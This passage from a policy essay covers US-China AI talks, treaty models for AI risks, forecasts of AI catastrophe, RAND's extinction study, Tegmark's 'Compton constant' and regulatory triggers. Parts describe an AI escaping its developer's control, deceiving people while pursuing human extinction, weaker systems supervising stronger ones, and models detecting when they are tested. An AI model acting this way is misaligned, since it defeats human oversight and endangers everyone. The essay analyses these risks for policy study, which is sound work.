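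The incident channel is the most concrete part of the agreement, and the Hugging Face attack shows why it could be useful. If American test agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, Beijing might take it for an act of war, or for the kind of sabotage that MAIM predicts. A prompt warning could prevent that misreading. But Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a law requiring companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He would include an agent that gained unauthorised access to websites in either country, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Neither government had said publicly by mid-November who would staff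 the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This would extend the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear launches. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement. The Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The governments have not defined a "major" action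 or explained how either would check the other's compliance. It is hard to see how an observer could tell whether a commander had considered an AI's recommendation or merely approved it.

In a 10 November speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), likewise wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had confirmed a second session for 27 November. It is unclear whether that session took place or what it achieved.

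Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but there are reasons to expect little. Trump says he wants "moderate regulations" jointly with China, but he has also promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. Even a separate memorandum on preventing military accidents was still unfinished in early December, partly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Still, the United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline in 1963, nine years before they first limited their missiles, so a modest start does not rule out a stronger agreement later.

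### Which treaty fits which danger

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for governing AI that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. It and the Biological Weapons Convention already ban the weapons and forbid members to help anyone make them, but neither provides a way to check AI models. Frontier models, like chemical plants, have mostly legitimate uses, so banning harmful uses makes more sense than banning the technology. Developers could declare models above a capability threshold, and inspectors could test them with the safeguards removed, much as they take samples from a factory's tanks. Challenge inspections would cover undeclared models. These checks have to be in place before anyone publishes or steals a model's weights. After that, the situation would be closer to that under the Biological Weapons Convention, where nobody can check compliance with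 the ban, and governments would have to rely on controlling DNA orders and laboratory materials.

Cyberattacks fit none of the three well, and the biological treaty is the nearest only because it has no inspectors. The tools run on ordinary computers, and showing them to an inspector would reveal the flaws they exploit. The major powers value and use cyberweapons, unlike biological weapons in 1972, so they are unlikely to give them up. They might accept limits on attacking targets such as hospitals and nuclear command systems, and agree to warn each other when an attack starts by accident. But the Soviet Union secretly continued its biological weapons program after signing the 1972 treaty, which suggests that a promise nobody can verify deserves little trust.

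Loss of control is the best candidate for IAEA-style inspection. The danger begins with the few developers that can train frontier models, and their large data centres resemble enrichment plants more than any other part of the AI industry does. Governments also have a better reason to comply than with most arms treaties, because a system that escapes its developer endangers the country that built it. Dividing members into two classes, as the NPT does, would be a mistake because the countries with the most advanced laboratories most need inspecting. A treaty could instead apply the same declarations, chip counts and checks on training to every country with enough compute, starting with the United States and China.

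Inspections would not catch every accident, so such a treaty should also copy the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a country to tell others promptly about an accident whose radiation could cross its borders. Governments adopted it in 1986, five months after Chernobyl, which the Soviet Union had acknowledged only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. The US-China incident channel could develop into a similar notification system for AI if the two governments agree on what they have to report.

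## How should governments decide while the danger is uncertain?

A licensing law or a chip treaty imposes burdens from its first day, but the disaster it is meant to prevent may never happen. Governments could choose much more easily if they knew how likely that disaster was. Several researchers have published odds of disaster from AI, nuclear war and pandemics, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the complaint that people who offer odds of an AI doomsday are "just giving you their gut feeling".

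### The published odds

The largest comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 experts on various risks and 89 "superforecasters", people who had made unusually accurate short-range predictions, mostly about politics and economics. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so for distant dates the organisers rewarded people who correctly predicted what the other participants would say.

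A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. For nuclear weapons, that means a major war rather than a single bomb. "Extinction" meant a population below 5,000. The philosopher Toby Ord defined existential catastrophe more broadly in *The Precipice* (2020), as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This could include a world in which people survived but had permanently lost control to machines.

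The AI forecasts in the table come from a write-up by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, the nuclear forecasts from the institute's account, and the biological forecasts from a write-up by Bridget Williams. The tournament figures are medians.

| Forecast | AI | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 1.8% |
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.012% |
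| Experts on each risk, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1.01% |
| Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% (engineered only) |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Anyone ranking the two dangers by these odds therefore has to specify the outcome. The AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12 per cent, and the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 8 per cent.

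The expert figures come from only 29 people for extinction from AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and seven for pathogens. These experts may also have been unusually worried about such risks. The organisers recruited partly through groups that study existential risk, and 42 per cent of the experts, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes these risks very seriously.

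The wording of a question can affect risk estimates even more than the choice of respondents. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that the public's estimate of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude when the question used odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less affected by wording, but nobody tested them in the same way.

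### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed mostly about what powerful AI would do, and less about how soon it would arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070 and estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent and the AI experts' median rose from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters', and under this assumption it was still six times as high.

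Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task, that people would fight back, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. The more worried participants answered that an AI might improve itself until it found a way, and that it might need to succeed only once.

Four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions too far in the future for them to face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

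In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 of its 172 questions that had been settled by then. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

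This is a good reason to trust the superforecasters' low odds for AI somewhat less, since they based those odds partly on an expectation of slow progress. It doesn't show that the experts were right about catastrophe. The two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects, and people who did well on the short-range questions were no more or less worried about the long-range risks than those who did poorly.

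### Why nuclear odds have a firmer basis

By 2022, forecasters had 77 years of experience with nuclear weapons, and no nuclear war had killed a tenth of humanity. If the chance of such a war had been above about 3.8 per cent a year, the chance of going 77 years without one would have been less than 5 per cent. Frontier chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years, which provides almost no information about the risk of a catastrophe on that scale, because the same calculation rules out only a yearly chance above about 53 per cent.

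Past experience with nuclear weapons is also more informative than past experience with AI, because a warhead from 1982 would do much the same damage as one from 2022. Governments can learn little from the AI models of 2022 about the dangers of those released in 2026.

Even so, estimates of nuclear risk depend heavily on judgement. The superforecasters' 4 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 works out at about 0.05 per cent a year, which is too low to establish from 77 years without one. Participants disagreed about whether to count Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and about how close the Cold War's near misses had come to disaster. One team wrote that these choices could change an estimate tenfold or more. The experts' odds of a nuclear catastrophe were twice the superforecasters', but their odds of human extinction from nuclear war were seven times as high. The institute thinks the wider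 gap on extinction came mainly from disagreement about the severity of nuclear winter, which nobody has experienced.

### Odds of an AI-assisted epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute later asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about a smaller and nearer danger, a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. That is roughly the ​death toll of the Hiroshima bombing, commonly estimated at about 70,000 to 140,000. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a leading team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If they stayed the same for ten years, those yearly risks would add up to about 3 per cent and 14 per cent.

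Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio ran tests and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

The experts seem to have made the opposite mistake about practical work. Before the results of the trial of AI help for laboratory novices were known, forecasters expected 27 per cent of the AI group to finish the three central tasks, but only 5 per cent did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters came closer than the biologists, and that most forecasters slightly lowered their odds for 2028 after seeing the results. A model that can pass a difficult virology test may therefore add less danger than the experts assumed, at least when beginners use it.

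### RAND's extinction study

Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, which became known for its work on nuclear strategy, doubted that such odds were much use to governments. Instead, he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to figure out how an AI could kill everybody. They started with the hypothesis that no scenario would conclusively show AI to be an extinction threat, then looked for a scenario that would. Vermeer describes the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025).

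The team concluded that some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. They considered a pandemic a more plausible cause of human extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but an AI might combine several pathogens and then find some way to kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The team also thought that a few hundred million tonnes of the most powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, but that ordinary carbon emissions could not.

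To cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt that as a goal, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed. Vermeer doesn't think this could happen by accident, though he accepts that someone might unintentionally build an AI that could do all four.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that an AI already in control would find it much easier to cause extinction. It could order some people to attack others, and it would have no deadline. The objection is fair for the later stages of the RAND scenarios, but it assumes the step that is hardest to predict, which is how the AI would gain control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited by Axios, judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

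The study is reassuring about extinction, but it doesn't show that AI is less dangerous than nuclear weapons. By RAND's standard, even the world's entire nuclear arsenal is not an extinction threat, so an AI could fall short of that standard and still be as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to calculate the danger themselves. In a 2025 paper, he and three students proposed a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. A Guardian article, archived on News Sniffer as *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, reports that Tegmark estimated a 90 per cent chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

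The name refers to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project. Before the first atomic test in July 1945, some of the project's scientists worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he had approved the test because the calculated odds were slightly below an acceptable limit. dev.ua, following the Guardian, gives that limit as one in three million, but the figure usually quoted from the interview is three in a million, nine times higher.

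There may never have been such a calculation. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, later insisted that ignition was impossible and that probability had nothing to do with it. Physicists had worked on the problem and largely dismissed it before the test, although the formal report did not appear until 1946. Jason Matheny, then director of the research centre CSET, left out this earlier work when he told the story as a warning that the calculations ruling out ignition came only after the test.

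Either way, the precedent is a poor fit. Compton's colleagues could calculate from known physics how fast a fireball would lose heat, but nobody has comparable equations for the behaviour of a superintelligent machine. Even physicists of that quality made bad mistakes. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react. For AI, Tegmark's paper estimated the chance of control by having weaker systems supervise stronger ones in four games. At one large gap in ability, the supervisors succeeded between about 9 and 52 per cent of the time, depending on the game.

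A published estimate would still be useful if it came with its assumptions, because outsiders could then challenge them. A company that had to publish a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its AI would also find it hard to explain why it was continuing. But a government should be wary of setting a legal limit on the estimate, because the company that calculated it could usually find defensible assumptions that kept it just below the limit.

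### A worked example

A government that does not know the exact odds of a catastrophe can still ask how high they would have to be to justify a policy. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a strict regime costs 100 units over its lifetime, that the catastrophe it guards against would cost 10,000, and that the regime halves the chance of that catastrophe. If the chance without the regime is *p*, the regime prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × *p* × 10,000, or 5,000*p*. This is more than the regime costs when *p* is above 2 per cent.

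With these numbers, the regime's expected benefit would barely exceed its cost at the superforecasters' 2.13 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, but would be six times its cost at the AI experts' 12 per cent. The result is just as sensitive to the other assumptions. If the catastrophe would cost 100,000 units, the break-even probability falls to 0.2 per cent. If rivals abroad carry on and the regime reduces the original risk by only a tenth, the break-even probability rises to 10 per cent.

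The regime may also create new dangers if officials abuse their power over AI companies or use the best models to stay in office. The table adds this possibility to the original example.

| Chance that the regime leads to abuse | Cost of the abuse | Expected cost added | Break-even chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 2% |
| 1% | 5,000 | 50 | 3% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 4% |
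| 5% | 10,000 | 500 | 12% |

In the last row, even someone who accepted the AI experts' figure would see no net benefit in the regime. A supporter of strict controls can answer this by designing the regime so that abuse is less likely, for instance by letting courts overturn its decisions. Citing a higher death toll from AI isn't an answer unless they also consider how bad a permanent dictatorship would be.

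*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, attempts a calculation like this with real quantities. It supposes that AI enables another 10 per cent of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them to plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 per cent to 1 per cent. The report equates this with 12,000 extra expected deaths, or about $100 billion, a year. On these figures, a policy that removed half of the extra risk would be worth about $50 billion a year. These estimates depend on expert judgement and on an ability that nobody has shown a model to have, so they are better for comparing policies than for predicting deaths.

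### Classifying early as a precaution

Some people would treat AI as a nuclear-tier threat now, before anyone knows whether it is one. Their best argument, which resembles Judge Warren's in the *Progressive* case, is that a legislature can repeal an unnecessary law but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. They conclude that governments should restrict AI first and relax the rules if the danger turns out to be small.

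A strict regime may also be hard to reverse, because agencies and protected companies will defend it. Precaution against the abuse of state power is therefore a reason not to create one. Vermeer also objects that people care a great deal about AI's benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that policymakers should deal with more urgent AI risks first, but it relied partly on signs that progress was stalling, and the models of 2026 have made that evidence outdated.

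Supporters can reply that the law could expire after, say, three years unless the legislature renewed it, and that it could apply only to a few dangerous abilities. The narrow scope is more convincing than the expiry date, because legislatures may keep renewing the law. Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001 and then renewed them repeatedly. A temporary ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models would be easier to defend than a full licensing system, because nobody can undo publication.

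### Building resilience instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case against nuclear-style controls in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They think it could transform society, but over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They think governments should avoid nonproliferation and aim for resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering quickly.

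They have two main objections to nonproliferation. It would be very hard to enforce, because knowledge of how to build models is widespread and the cost keeps falling. It would also leave a few companies in charge of the technology, so that one failure or one stolen model could affect everyone. They would put most defences outside the model, at later stages of an attack. A model can't distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, but an email filter can check the sender and the link. For the same reason, they would rather strengthen the screening of DNA orders and the security of computer networks than rely on models to refuse requests. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI, so the money would not be wasted if the danger proved small.

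The case for resilience is weakest for an attack that does most of its damage before anyone can respond. A contagious engineered virus could spread around the world before factories had made a vaccine. Slow adoption of AI is also less reassuring here than for the economy, because a terrorist doesn't have to wait for regulators or retrain a workforce.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that a fragile barrier would not stop such an attack either, and would encourage governments to neglect the vaccine factories. But the choice may be less stark than they suggest. In the institute's 2025 study, experts estimated that the yearly risk of an epidemic would rise to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They estimated that it would fall to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also prevented jailbreaking and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers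 and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, though only DNA screening is the kind of defence that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer.

### Setting triggers in advance

A government could instead start with light rules and write into law what evidence would tighten them. Dario Amodei's plan had stages of this kind but left the trigger for the stricter stage vague. A law could be more specific, as in this illustration:

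1. From the start, developers of frontier models accept outside tests and report serious incidents.
2. If a controlled trial finds that a model at least doubles trained people's success at making a known pathogen, no developer may publish the weights of a model that capable.
3. If independent experts find that a model can replace the rare specialists needed to make a new pathogen, developers need a licence to train anything more powerful.

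Waiting is valuable if the tests work. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is a one in five chance that AI is dangerous. If it is, the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, and otherwise it is zero, so the overall chance is 2 per cent. The strict regime from the earlier example would only break even if adopted immediately. Suppose a government instead spends 5 units on tests and adopts the regime only if they detect danger. If the danger is real, the tests have a 50 per cent chance of detecting it in time, and they never raise a false alarm. The government's expected costs are 15 units and it prevents an expected loss of 50, for an expected net benefit of 35.

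The advantage of triggers disappears if the danger is more likely. With a three in five chance that AI is dangerous, adopting the regime immediately is 200 units better, and triggers would do as well only if the tests detected the danger in time in at least 85 per cent of cases. The argument for triggers therefore gets weaker as evidence of danger accumulates, even before any trigger goes off.

Critics can reasonably doubt that the tests are that good. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. They think these assessments exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned at the laboratory bench, and cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. If they are right, a trial that tests beginners'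 laboratory skills could miss the danger. The virology test could instead overstate it. A law based on that test would have tightened the rules in April 2025, shortly before a trial in which AI made no clear difference to novices.

A legislature could reduce the damage from a flawed test by requiring several kinds of test and letting a worrying result on any one of them trigger stricter rules. It could also apply the stricter rules by default when a developer refuses a test or the model seems to detect that it is being tested. These measures would cause more false alarms, so the early steps should impose little burden and be easy to reverse. The law should also state the conditions for relaxing each rule, such as a repeat trial that finds no significant effect or a new vaccine against the relevant pathogen. Otherwise, one mistaken result could leave a harmless model under permanent restrictions.
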